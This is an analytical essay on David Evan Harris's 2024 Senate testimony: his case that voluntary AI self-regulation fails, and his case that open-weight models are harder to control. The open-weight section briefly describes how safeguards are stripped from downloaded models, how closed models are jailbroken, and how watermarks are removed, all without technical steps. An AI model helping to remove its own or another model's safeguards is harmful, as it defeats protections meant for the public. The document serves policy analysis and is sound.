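# David Evan Harris on industry self-regulation and open-weight AI models

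## Harris's career and the 2024 Senate hearing

David Evan Harris teaches AI ethics at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2018 to 2023 he worked at Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, on teams that dealt with elections and AI ethics. In his articles and his testimony to the US Senate, he argues that AI companies will not reliably police themselves, so safety rules must be legally binding. He also argues that AI models anyone can download should not be exempt from those rules.

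Harris came to the technology industry from social science. According to *David Evan Harris*, a profile by the University of California research institute CITRIS, he earned a bachelor's degree at Berkeley in the political economy of environment and development, then a master's in sociology at the University of São Paulo, and led research at the Institute for the Future from 2008 to 2018. He uses interviews, ethnography, surveys and scenario planning to study how AI systems affect people and institutions, rather than building the systems himself. He began teaching at Berkeley's Haas School of Business in 2015, according to Coursalytics' *David Harris*, three years before he joined Facebook.

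He is now a Chancellor's Public Scholar at Berkeley and a continuing lecturer at Haas, where he teaches AI ethics, social media and civic technology. CITRIS also lists him as a senior research fellow at the International Computer Science Institute and a senior adviser at the Psychology of Technology Institute. Tech Policy Press' *David Evan Harris* lists policy roles at the Brennan Center for Justice, where he advises on AI and elections, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, and the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). Harris worked on state bills with CITED. The nonprofit California Common Cause set it up in November 2023, according to a California Senate background paper.

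### The two Meta teams

At Meta, Harris managed researchers on civic integrity and later on responsible AI. The civic integrity team worked on election interference, misinformation, hate speech, networks of fake accounts acting together, and harassment of activists, journalists and politicians. Alex Heath, a reporter at The Information, placed the team at the centre of the arguments over posts by Donald Trump and over Facebook's influence in fragile countries such as Myanmar. The responsible AI work dealt with whether the company's own systems treated groups of people fairly, and who was accountable when they did not.

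Harris told senators in September 2024, "Today, those two safety teams do not exist." The wording comes from Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), which is lightly edited and contains transcription errors, such as "notify" apps for "nudify" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The statement is accurate about civic integrity, but a listener could easily read too much into it. Facebook broke up that team in 2020, about three years before Harris left. Heath, working from internal memos, reported that the company was moving roughly 300 people into a larger organisation, Central Integrity, under the vice president Guy Rosen, so the team's staff at first kept working at the company. The team's head, Samidh Chakrabarti, was expecting to look for another role.

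The available evidence suggests that the work then shrank, but it is not conclusive. In 2020 Mark Zuckerberg met regularly with an election team that drew more than 300 people from across the company. By the 2022 midterms roughly 60 people worked primarily on elections, according to Editor & Publisher's *As midterms loom, elections are no longer top priority for Meta CEO*. Others split their time between elections and other projects, so the drop from 300 to 60 overstates the loss by an unknown amount. Chakrabarti, by then a former employee, objected in August 2022 that Meta's midterm plans did not mention temporary changes to ranking, the process that decides which posts people see first. He called the omission "a big step backwards from 2020" in a comment collected in *Facebook Election Backsliding*, by the advocacy group Accountable Tech.

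The responsible AI team, where Harris was a research manager, also no longer existed when he testified. He did not tell the senators where its members went or whether anyone had taken over its duties. The civic integrity case suggests that both details matter.

### Weights, open models and voluntary commitments

Harris's second claim depends on a technical distinction. An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The resulting numbers are the model's weights. Running the model means using the weights to do arithmetic on a user's request, so anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run the model and alter it.

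With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface, and the developer can refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes so that it summarises them better, while someone else might use the same technique to stop a model from refusing harmful requests. Harris worries that a developer who has released weights can never get them back.

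Many people call open-weight models "open source", although a developer may publish the weights while withholding the training data or attaching a restrictive licence. Harris told the subcommittee that "open weights" was the clearest term, then offered "unsecured" as an alternative, a term that is also a criticism. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist who testified beside him, objected to treating openness as a yes-or-no question and described it as a gradient. She gave the example of gating, which requires people to supply personal information or show a training certificate before they can access a model. Gating limits who can get the model from the developer, but the developer can't control what recipients do with the file afterwards.

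Voluntary self-regulation, the target of Harris's first claim, means safety rules or pledges that a company adopts itself and can drop without legal penalty. The best-known American example at the time was a set of commitments that seven AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. At a hearing days later, Senator Richard Blumenthal complained that they were unspecific and unenforceable (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). Voluntary arrangements can also have substance. Shortly before Harris testified, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models before and after release. Mitchell and another witness, Helen Toner, welcomed the deal, and Toner added that its value would depend on the timing and depth of the access.

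### The hearing of 17 September 2024

Harris testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, presided, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) records, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in that Congress. Blumenthal's office announced in *Blumenthal and Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that the hearing would examine guardrails for consumers and what experts had seen first-hand inside the industry. Hawley said he wanted to hear from insiders because the executives who had testified earlier always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they were saying.

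The senators already had a proposal on the table, the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, and Blumenthal went through its contents at the start:

- Companies doing high-risk AI development would need a licence and would have to meet transparency requirements.
- An independent oversight body with AI expertise would administer and enforce the law alongside existing agencies.
- Companies would be liable when their products breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other harm.
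- Rules on watermarking and disclosure would tell people when AI is in use.

Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, emphasized enforcement most. The framework was still an outline, and he told colleagues the legislative text would be ready "very, very shortly". According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of a hearing a year earlier, a separate bill from the two senators would deny AI companies immunity under Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post.

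Three of the four witnesses came from other parts of the industry. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 to 2023, warned that leading companies were pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a serious goal. She asked for what she called light-touch measures, such as outside audits, transparency and whistleblower protections.

William Saunders resigned from OpenAI in February 2024 after three years there. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he gave the company's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". He told the senators that such a system could plausibly arrive in as little as three years. He also said that for long periods, security gaps would have let him or hundreds of other employees steal GPT-4.

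Mitchell, who had worked at Google and was by then at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, stressed that developers understand little about how training data shapes a model's output. She wanted them to analyse their data and consider foreseeable harms before building anything.

Harris focused instead on bias in AI systems, deepfakes and elections, and, more recently, harm to children. He stressed this difference when Blumenthal asked for predictions about human-level AI, and said the answer might not matter much to a legislator. He had attended conferences run by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, along with many people working to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and as a sociologist he had found it hard to decide what he thought of that danger. But he wanted the same policies they did: liability, licensing, registration, and some way of showing where content came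 from.

Harris's argument is useful in a divided field, but it helps more with choosing tools than with deciding how strictly to apply them. Toner told Hawley that whether OpenAI's safety procedures were adequate depended entirely on how fast its research progressed. Two people who both want licensing can still disagree about which models should need a licence, and that disagreement may well result from different forecasts of AI progress, which Harris would like to set aside.

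Harris testified under oath, and he could describe first-hand what his teams worked on, what colleagues told him about their careers, and how lobbyists behaved around the California bills he had helped to write. Beyond that he relied on other people's work. When Blumenthal asked whether safety teams had shrunk at every company, Harris cited a report by the group Free Press and press accounts of the layoffs at Twitter. Blumenthal described all four witnesses as having left companies over safety concerns. Nobody was there to speak for Meta, Google or OpenAI. Testimony from such a panel can establish that safeguards failed in particular places, but not how often they fail across the industry. Harris also had a political stake, since two of the bills he had worked on were awaiting the governor's signature, as he told the senators in his opening statement.

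Harris asked the senators to take away three points. The first was that "voluntary self-regulation is a myth", because a company that holds back leaves room for a less careful rival. He granted that the White House commitments were a step forward but said he had seen very little clear progress on them.

His second point was that the framework and bills by members of the committee already contained many of the remedies. He considered two essential, liability for AI companies and hard-to-remove provenance data, meaning labels or hidden signals that show where content came from. These were fair principles, but the hard parts of the drafting were still ahead. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked why existing tort and contract law would not be enough, and Toner replied that nobody could yet say clearly how responsibility should be divided among the companies involved in an AI product.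 Open-weight models make that question harder, since the person who fine-tunes a model may have no connection with the company that trained it.

Third, Harris said there was still time. Blumenthal had worried aloud that the horse was out of the barn, and Harris answered with a list of abuses he expected but thought were not yet widespread: realistic video deepfakes, live audio fakes that could talk to millions of people at once, personalised calls spreading election disinformation, and automated sexual schemes aimed at children. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an account by someone who attended, lists "not too late to act" among the messages the witnesses shared. That message is in tension with what Harris said later that afternoon about open weights. If nobody can recall a released model, it is too late to contain those already released, and a new law can reach only the people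 who host or use the copies and the developers who have yet to publish their models.

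## Why Harris says voluntary self-regulation fails

Harris's case against voluntary rules is mostly about competition. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024), which he filed for the Senate hearing, he wrote that when one company tries to be responsible, a less responsible one "steps in to fill the void". He didn't spell out the steps, but the argument needs four:

1. Safety measures cost a company something, such as users, revenue or time.
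2. A rival that skips those measures gains what the careful company loses.
3. No company can force its rivals to be careful too.
4. So careful companies either drop their safeguards or lose ground, and only rules that bind everyone will last.

Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The profits in the table below are invented, and firm A's comes first in each cell.

| | B keeps safeguards | B drops safeguards |
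|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safeguards** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **A drops safeguards** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Firm A earns 2 more by dropping its safeguards, whatever firm B does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if B keeps its safeguards, and 4 instead of 2 if B drops them. B is in the same position, so both firms drop their safeguards and earn 4 each, although they would have earned 6 each by keeping them. A joint promise to keep the safeguards doesn't change this, because each firm still gains 2 by breaking it.

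A penalty can change the outcome. If a firm expects to lose 3 by dropping its safeguards, then dropping them yields 5 against a careful rival and 1 against a careless one, and keeping them is better in both cases. Any expected loss above 2 is enough, but if regulators catch only half of the violations, the fine has to be above 4.

The result depends on the numbers, which a critic can dispute. Rachel Orey of the Bipartisan Policy Center told PBS that AI companies have a "vested interest" in nobody using their tools to undermine elections. If a scandal would cut the careless firm's 8 to 5, each firm would keep its safeguards as long as the other did. Firms also compete year after year, so they can punish a rival that cheats if they can see it cheating. Voluntary rules therefore have a better chance where outsiders can check whether firms follow them.

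### Facebook, TikTok and Google

Harris's main example is from 2018, the year he joined Facebook. The company wanted time on its platforms to be "time well spent", so it showed people fewer viral videos and more posts from friends and family. He told the senators that TikTok readily filled the gap, and that Facebook and Instagram later tried to win users back with Reels, short videos much like the ones they had cut back. He gave no figures, and his own job was on the civic integrity team.

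Mark Zuckerberg told investors in January 2018 that showing fewer viral videos, along with other changes, had reduced time spent on Facebook by roughly 50 million hours a day. Facebook had about 1.4 billion daily users, so that was around two minutes per user.

It is much harder to show that TikTok grew because of this. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, merged it in August 2018 with Musical.ly, an app that American teenagers already used heavily. TikTok also chooses videos mainly based on what a person has watched, so a newcomer doesn't need friends on the app to enjoy it. TikTok might well have grown as fast if Facebook hadn't changed its feed.

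The 2018 change is also a doubtful example of responsible behaviour. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, citing internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had warned the new ranking was making discussion on the site angrier because it rewarded posts that drew comments and reshares. This suggests a different argument for outside checks, since a company can be wrong about whether its own safety measure works.

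Harris included better evidence in his appendices, a New York Times article about how the industry reacted to ChatGPT, based on internal documents and interviews with more than 80 executives and researchers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by 12 December Google's top lawyer, Kent Walker, was presenting a "green lane" plan for faster approvals to the executives who reviewed the safety of its products. One topic was "What are we missing in order to fast-track approvals?" Google kept safeguards, limiting the rollout of its own chatbot and calling it an experiment, and one executive said his standards were as high as ever. But in this case the pressure on safety review clearly came after a rival's launch, and within two weeks of it.

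Other witnesses described something similar at OpenAI. In Hendrix's transcript, Toner cites public reports that Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board meant to coordinate the two companies. She also mentions staff concerns that OpenAI had not fully carried out its safety commitments before it launched a voice assistant one day ahead of a Google event. Saunders, who had worked there, said the company often set a release date first and then decided how much safety work to do. His account seems to illustrate premise 1, with time as the resource that safety work uses.

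### The story of the bear

Harris told Blumenthal a story that he said circulates in at least two of the biggest technology companies. In the story, the companies are people running from a bear, which represents the Senate and other regulators. The bear eats the slowest runner, so the others only need to stay ahead of whoever is last.

The published wording is garbled. Harris introduces the story as "sine in nature", almost certainly "ursine", or bear-like. The moral appears as "just don't be the second slowest", but the second slowest runner narrowly escapes. Harris may have misspoken or been mistranscribed. He then explained that he meant a company is safe as long as it can point to another doing worse at trust and safety, the work of protecting users from abuse and harmful content.

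Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst company employs 50 people on safety and regulators punish only the worst. Every other company can get by with 51. If the worst company cuts its team to 10, the others can cut theirs to 11. Under a fixed standard of 100, a rival's cuts give nobody else any room, and regulators can punish every company that falls short. (A headcount would be a poor standard in practice, since a company could hire 100 people and ignore them.)

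The story also allows for safety to improve, because the company in last place has a reason to overtake another, which could push every company to try harder. The danger comes when one company stops trying. Twitter may have been that company after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. Harris cited reports that Musk let go of 81% of the staff, but he gave no evidence that other companies cut their teams because Twitter had.

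### Careers and cuts in safety teams

In Harris's account, some of the problem would exist even without competitors. Early in his time at Facebook, an acquaintance told him they never joined teams like civic integrity because "you can never show impact" in a performance review. If such a team prevents harm, nobody can prove that the harm would otherwise have happened. Harris had also heard of people being asked to show that their work had reduced the number of public relations emergencies.

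These are anecdotes, and no one on the panel offered promotion data. Mitchell described the same pattern from her own career and added that people who work on safety get promoted more slowly, so fewer reach positions where they could change a company's priorities. A binding standard might help a little, because employees could cite meeting a legal requirement in their performance reviews.

The cuts are better documented. Free Press (2023), an advocacy group, found that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had removed 17 policies against hate and disinformation and laid off more than 40,000 employees and contractors. That total covers all kinds of jobs, but Free Press said "many" were in trust and safety, which supports Harris's claim that those teams shrank but doesn't show by how much.

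Besides competition, another possible cause is the weaker job market for tech workers, which an essay in Tech Policy Press links to the declining influence of trust and safety staff. In 2020, when employees were pressing Facebook to act on a post by Donald Trump, Zuckerberg told Trump, "I have a staff problem." Two years later, many of those employees had lost their jobs. On this account, companies had restrained themselves partly because of pressure from staff who were hard to replace, and did so less once those staff lost their bargaining power.

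Harris volunteered an exception, and warned Blumenthal that he wouldn't like it. TikTok had been hiring many of the people the other companies let go. This doesn't fit well with the Facebook case, where TikTok was the less responsible rival, but it fits the bear story quite well. In April 2024 Congress had passed a law to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, so TikTok faced a more immediate threat of government action than any other social media company.

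### "Shall" and "may"

Harris also says that companies weaken binding rules while lawmakers are still writing them. He testified that technology lobbyists in California, sometimes working through industry groups, asked legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may" in bills. With that change, a company that would have been required to label AI-made images, for example, could choose whether to do so. He said sponsors of bolder bills were told they would have to weaken them, sometimes over several rounds.

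Harris saw this process himself, so his account of it is stronger evidence than the career stories. But he named no bill, company or amendment. Successive drafts of a bill would show whether the wording changed, though not always who asked for the change.

Harris listed leaders of nine companies, besides Anthropic's Dario Amodei, as calling for regulation, and argued that AI companies "don't even trust themselves". The quoted statements vary in how strongly they support regulation. Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Google's parent company, called AI "too important not to regulate", but Arvind Krishna of IBM favoured regulation "as long as it is light touch", and Zuckerberg said only that Congress should engage with AI to support innovation and safeguards.

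At the hearing, Harris suggested that the lobbyists might not be talking to their chief executives. He writes, more convincingly, that the leaders may want regulation but "often do not want *that* regulation". In terms of the payoff table, each firm would like a rule that stops its rivals from dropping safeguards and burdens it as little as possible, so it can sincerely ask for a law and still oppose most drafts.

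### How far companies kept their pledges

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed how far each of the 16 companies that eventually signed the 2023 commitments had kept them. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on about 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

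The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13.3%. Harris's assessment at the hearing, "very little clear progress", is therefore too harsh for the leading companies but about right for some of the others.

The results on individual items are more informative than the average. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also serves as good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing information with the government. On "empowering trust and safety teams", the item closest to Harris's old job, only Google and Inflection earned the point, which required a company to identify such a team and document that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

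Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights from theft, with 11 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure must be right, because with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed about 21%.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company may have done the work without disclosing it, which is quite likely with security. High scores can mislead too, as several companies that didn't make AI audio or images got full marks for labelling them. The scores also don't measure what the pledges changed. Companies might have taken the same steps anyway, as Rishi Bommasani, one of the co-authors, had told MIT Technology Review in a 2024 article that Harris attached to his testimony.

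One result is hard to reconcile with the competition argument. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. If competition always weakened safeguards, the companies competing hardest should have scored lowest. The Forum's members are also richer and more closely watched, which may outweigh the pressure to neglect safety, at least for measures that don't delay a product.

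The other pledge Harris mentioned was the AI Elections Accord of February 2024, in which technology companies promised to combat deceptive AI content about elections. The Brennan Center called the accord's eight pledges "entirely unenforceable", and CyberScoop reported that Harris and the center's Larry Norden wanted monthly public reports to show that such agreements were "more than PR window-dressing". The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reviewed the companies' own accounts. About 85% of the signatories answered a senator's request for information, but fewer than half reported progress on the accord's website. The accord had no agreed measures and no provision for audits, so outsiders often couldn't verify the answers. Harris advises the Brennan Center, so the review isn't a fully independent check on his view, though the response rates are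 simple counts.

The elections went better than many people had feared. The Brennan Center acknowledged that there was no direct evidence of AI disinformation changing a major result. Frazier (2025), in *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections*, gave part of the credit to AI labs and part to public policies. This is a fair reply to the claim that self-regulation is a "myth", but it doesn't separate the effect of the pledges from that of the laws. It also doesn't show whether the companies will continue their efforts. In June 2026, Verified Voting (2026) was still asking them to commit to the accord for future elections.

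Voluntary pledges can also prepare the way for law. The companies said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, and President Biden's executive order on AI then expanded on them. Publishing a safety framework began as company policy and is now a legal duty in California. But President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, while nobody formally withdrew the voluntary commitments. Premise 4 therefore needs a qualification, because a binding rule lasts only as long as the government wants it to, although a statute is harder to undo than an executive order.

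### Anthropic's reversal and the charge of regulatory capture

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause AI development. The Next Web reported in November that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" had cited this decision. A unilateral pause puts a company in the top-right cell of the payoff table, where it stays careful while its rival doesn't. Harris's argument predicts that a company won't stay there for long. The reversal fits that prediction, but it doesn't by itself prove that competition caused it.

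Amodei's own writing that year comes close to Harris's argument, however. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, called the measures that Anthropic and other safety advocates had backed so far, such as transparency laws, "not enough". In September he warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives", in a passage quoted by Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

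In November, Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" proposed a law for all frontier AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the labs, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

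David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry, or its leading companies, bends regulation to its own advantage. Fixed costs are one way this happens. If compliance costs a hypothetical $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up with $30 million may have to close.

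Some supporters of regulation share the suspicion. Karpf wants AI companies to face binding rules, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is wrong to reject regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

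Amodei could be right that voluntary restraint fails and still propose rules that suit his company. Harris allowed for this in 2024, when he warned Congress about what the chief executives wanted and urged it to use unbiased technical and legal advisers. He shares some of Sacks's suspicion but wants someone other than the companies to draft the rules.

Whether Amodei's plan would entrench Anthropic depends on the provision. The waiting period would bind the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and would barely affect a small start-up. Risk assessments and resident evaluators would burden smaller labs more, unless Congress exempted them or covered the costs.

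## Why Harris considers open-weight models harder to control

Harris took up this subject after Meta's language model LLaMA leaked. Meta offered the model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but within days anyone could download the full model online, according to *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office. That June, Hawley and Senator Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk of releasing LLaMA.

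The same month, Harris warned in The Guardian that anyone with enough computing power could now run LLaMA without any safety systems. According to CITRIS's summary, the dangers he described were mostly political, such as more convincing misinformation and scripts for fake videos of candidates. In July, Meta deliberately published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. Harris then shifted from criticizing careless guarding of weights to criticizing the decision to publish them. He made his full case that December in *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI* (2023), and IEEE Spectrum ran a version in January 2024 under the headline "Open-Source AI Is Uniquely Dangerous".

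### Why he says "unsecured"

President Biden's executive order on AI used the phrase "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". Harris thought this was accurate but clumsy, and the best acronym he could make from it was DUM-WAM. He also rejected "open source", partly because it refers to licences, and criminals and hostile intelligence services don't care about licence terms. He chose "unsecured" to convey both that the developer has left the weights unprotected and that the model threatens security.

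Only the first of those is true by definition, so a reader who accepts the term has already accepted part of the argument. A small open-weight model that translates menus is unsecured in the first sense but poses no threat. The word also implies that closed models are secure, although users regularly jailbreak them (get them to break their own rules), and the security gaps that Saunders described at OpenAI left even closed weights open to theft.

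Harris's position is milder than the word "unsecured" suggests. He wrote that "not all unsecured models pose a threat", and that developers should be free to release a model if they can show that nobody can repurpose it for harm. He also supports open source in general. His students have written about 439,000 words for Wikipedia, and the Global Lives Project, which he founded, has put nearly 500 hours of video on the Internet Archive under Creative Commons licences. He doesn't want any single company to decide who can use AI.

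### His nine reasons

Harris gives nine reasons why someone with bad intentions would almost always prefer an open-weight model. Several overlap, and they fit into four groups.

| Problem | Harris's reasons |
|---|---|
| The developer loses sight of use | No monitoring; no rate limits; bulk profiling of potential victims |
| Users can change the model | Safeguards removed; fine-tuning for abuse; help with dangerous materials |
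| Release can't be undone | No recall or patch |
| Harm spreads to other systems | Attacks that also work on closed models; watermark removal |

When someone runs a model on their own computer, the developer doesn't know who they are and can't see what they ask for, so it can't notice abuse. A reporter for Transformer asked Meta how it enforced the terms of use for its Llama models and got no answer. *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* says he could find no public case of enforcement.

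Rate limits, which cap how much each user can produce, disappear too. Suppose a closed service allows 100 images a day per account, and a home computer makes one image every five seconds. The computer can make 17,280 a day, which would take about 173 accounts on the closed service. A determined abuser could open that many, but doing so takes effort and leaves traces.

Harris considers open-weight models harder to control partly because users can change them. One of his students installed a version of Llama 2 without its safety features on a laptop in 15 minutes. It gave "compelling, if not fully coherent" answers to questions about bombs and mass killing. The answers show that the safeguards were gone, but not that they would have worked or were any better than what the student could have found with a search engine.

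Harris also describes GPT-4Chan, a model that its creator fine-tuned to produce hate speech. Hugging Face took it down after more than 1,500 downloads, but copies remained elsewhere. People can also jailbreak closed models, but the developers can fix each weakness for every user at once.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. If Meta discovered a dangerous ability in a model it had already released, it could publish a safer version, but people who wanted the dangerous one would keep it. Developers therefore risk learning about a danger only when it is too late to withdraw the model. Tests before release cover only misuses that somebody has thought of, and new fine-tuning techniques or added tools can make an old model more capable.

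Researchers have used open-weight models to develop jailbreaks that sometimes also work on closed ones. People can also use open-weight models to reword text or alter images so that hidden AI labels no longer work. These harms are real, but they are weak reasons to stop any particular new release, because attackers can already do both with existing models.

Harris worries most about well-organised groups such as intelligence agencies and criminal syndicates. Training a leading model can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few of these groups could build their own, while hundreds or thousands could use a free one. He compares restricting access to such models to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison works better before a model is released than after, because every bomb needs its own nuclear material, while a released model is a file that can be copied easily.

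### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The case Harris pursued furthest concerns Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that Runway made with computing power paid for by Stability AI. In mid-2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn, a child-protection nonprofit, reported in *Generative ML and CSAM* that people were using open image models to produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

That December, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) examined LAION-5B, a public dataset of more than five billion image links, parts of which had been used to train the Stable Diffusion models. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material and used other automated methods to look for material the databases lacked. He found 3,226 suspected instances, of which outside organisations validated 1,008, according to 404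 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed*. LAION, the nonprofit behind the dataset, took it offline.

Harris told the Senate that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was "trained on thousands of images of CSAM", shortly after Blumenthal had also said "thousands". The confirmed figure is about one thousand, but it covers the whole dataset, so it doesn't establish how many of the images were used to train this model. Thiel wrote that anyone who had downloaded the dataset's linked images in late 2023 would possess "thousands of illegal images", which may be the source of the number. Harris had been more careful in his own article a few weeks before the hearing, where he wrote "hundreds".

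He wrote that article with Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI. They asked Hugging Face and Civitai, another site that hosts models, why the sites still offered Stable Diffusion 1.5. It was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face, with over 6 million downloads in the previous month, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). (One user or automated system can download a model many times, so this isn't a count of people.) Hugging Face's spokesperson didn't answer directly, but said that the company didn't tolerate CSAM and encouraged people to use a safer version.

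At the end of August 2024 the model disappeared from Hugging Face. The company said it hadn't removed the model and referred the authors to Runway, which didn't reply. Harris later testified that Runway had taken it down, "perhaps in response to my outreach, perhaps not". Civitai kept the model and hundreds of others derived from it, saying it didn't know what data the developers had used and would act only on evidence of misuse. Harris told the senators that users had since uploaded dozens more versions to Hugging Face.

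Mitchell, who worked there, said she hadn't known this. She also said that searching a dataset for the illegal images can itself break the law. That is a good reason for governments to help with the search, but Harris's request was easier to meet because Stanford had already linked this model to the dataset, and a host could block uploads under the same name.

The case supports Harris's claim that nobody can recall a model, but it also shows that hosts can make one harder to find. Most people use what is easy to find, so removing a model from the main sites could prevent a lot of casual misuse even if determined users keep their copies. Thiel recommended this, telling PBS that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download".

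Harris also used the case as evidence against voluntary pledges. In April 2024, a group of companies had committed to Safety by Design, a set of principles for keeping AI from producing CSAM, which included limiting the distribution of models that make it. Harris told the senators he believed Hugging Face had signed, but it had not. *All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten signatories, including Civitai and Stability AI but not Hugging Face or Runway. According to Thorn (2024), Hugging Face had helped write the paper behind the principles, which may explain the mistake. Hugging Face was still missing from the list that Thorn (2025) published in March 2025.

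So neither the model's creator nor its biggest host had broken this pledge. Civitai is the better example for Harris because it had signed it and kept offering the model.

### How much harm does a release add?

The main objection to Harris's list is that it compares an open-weight model with a well-run closed one, when the right comparison is with everything an abuser could already use. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) developed this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They call the difference marginal risk. To estimate it, they would:

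1. Say exactly who might do what with the model.
2. Measure how much of that harm happens already without open models.
3. Check how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could cope with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

They found that existing research on several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, was too incomplete to settle the question. The US Commerce Department reached a similar conclusion in July 2024, saying there was not enough evidence to show that restricting weights was justified at the time, "nor that restrictions will never be appropriate in the future", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Regulators are misguided in efforts to restrict open-source AI*.

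Harris's case is strongest for sexual images. Face-swapping tools already existed, but *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open image models "a significant step-change" because even people without technical skills could use them. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation found more than 11,000 AI-generated images on a single dark web forum and judged nearly 3,000 of them criminal.

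Closed models can cause this harm as well. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X got Grok, a closed model, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. X then restricted the feature, though it should have done so sooner. Runway has no way to restrict copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 like this.

Harris's strongest argument for treating open-weight models differently from closed ones is that their release cannot be reversed. His argument about lost monitoring applies to people who run the models themselves, but many people use them through cloud companies that could monitor that use. Open-weight models' safeguards can be removed, but this is a difference of degree, since closed models are also vulnerable, though their developers can keep repairing them. His argument about spread to other systems is the weakest.

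Much of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Harris wants developers to show that a model is safe before they release it, while under the marginal-risk argument, governments should have evidence of added harm before they restrict it. The second standard is harder to meet than it looks because of the monitoring problem Harris describes. OpenAI can report which accounts it banned for running influence campaigns, but nobody has such records for models on private computers, so the shortage of evidence may partly result from that problem.

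### Gated access and the benefits of openness

Gated access, which Mitchell described at the hearing, is a middle course. In *Written Testimony* (2024), she took a similar approach to transparency, in which a company might disclose some things only to accredited organisations. Her employer, Hugging Face (2024), similarly argued to the Commerce Department that a developer can reach a wide variety of people without reaching a large number, for example by letting an independent organisation grant access for specific research.

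LLaMA shows the risk of this approach, because access was gated and the weights leaked anyway. Suppose each recipient has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights. The chance of a leak is then about 5% with 50 recipients and 63% with 1,000. Gating works much better when the weights stay on the developer's servers and approved researchers use the model remotely, although researchers then depend on the company's permission and can't examine everything.

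That dependence is one of the best arguments for open weights. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model's inner workings, repeat an experiment on exactly the same version, and publish results the developer dislikes. A hospital can run one without sending patient records to another company. Supporters also say that sharing models increases competition and distributes power (Tech Brew, 2024, interview with Bommasani).

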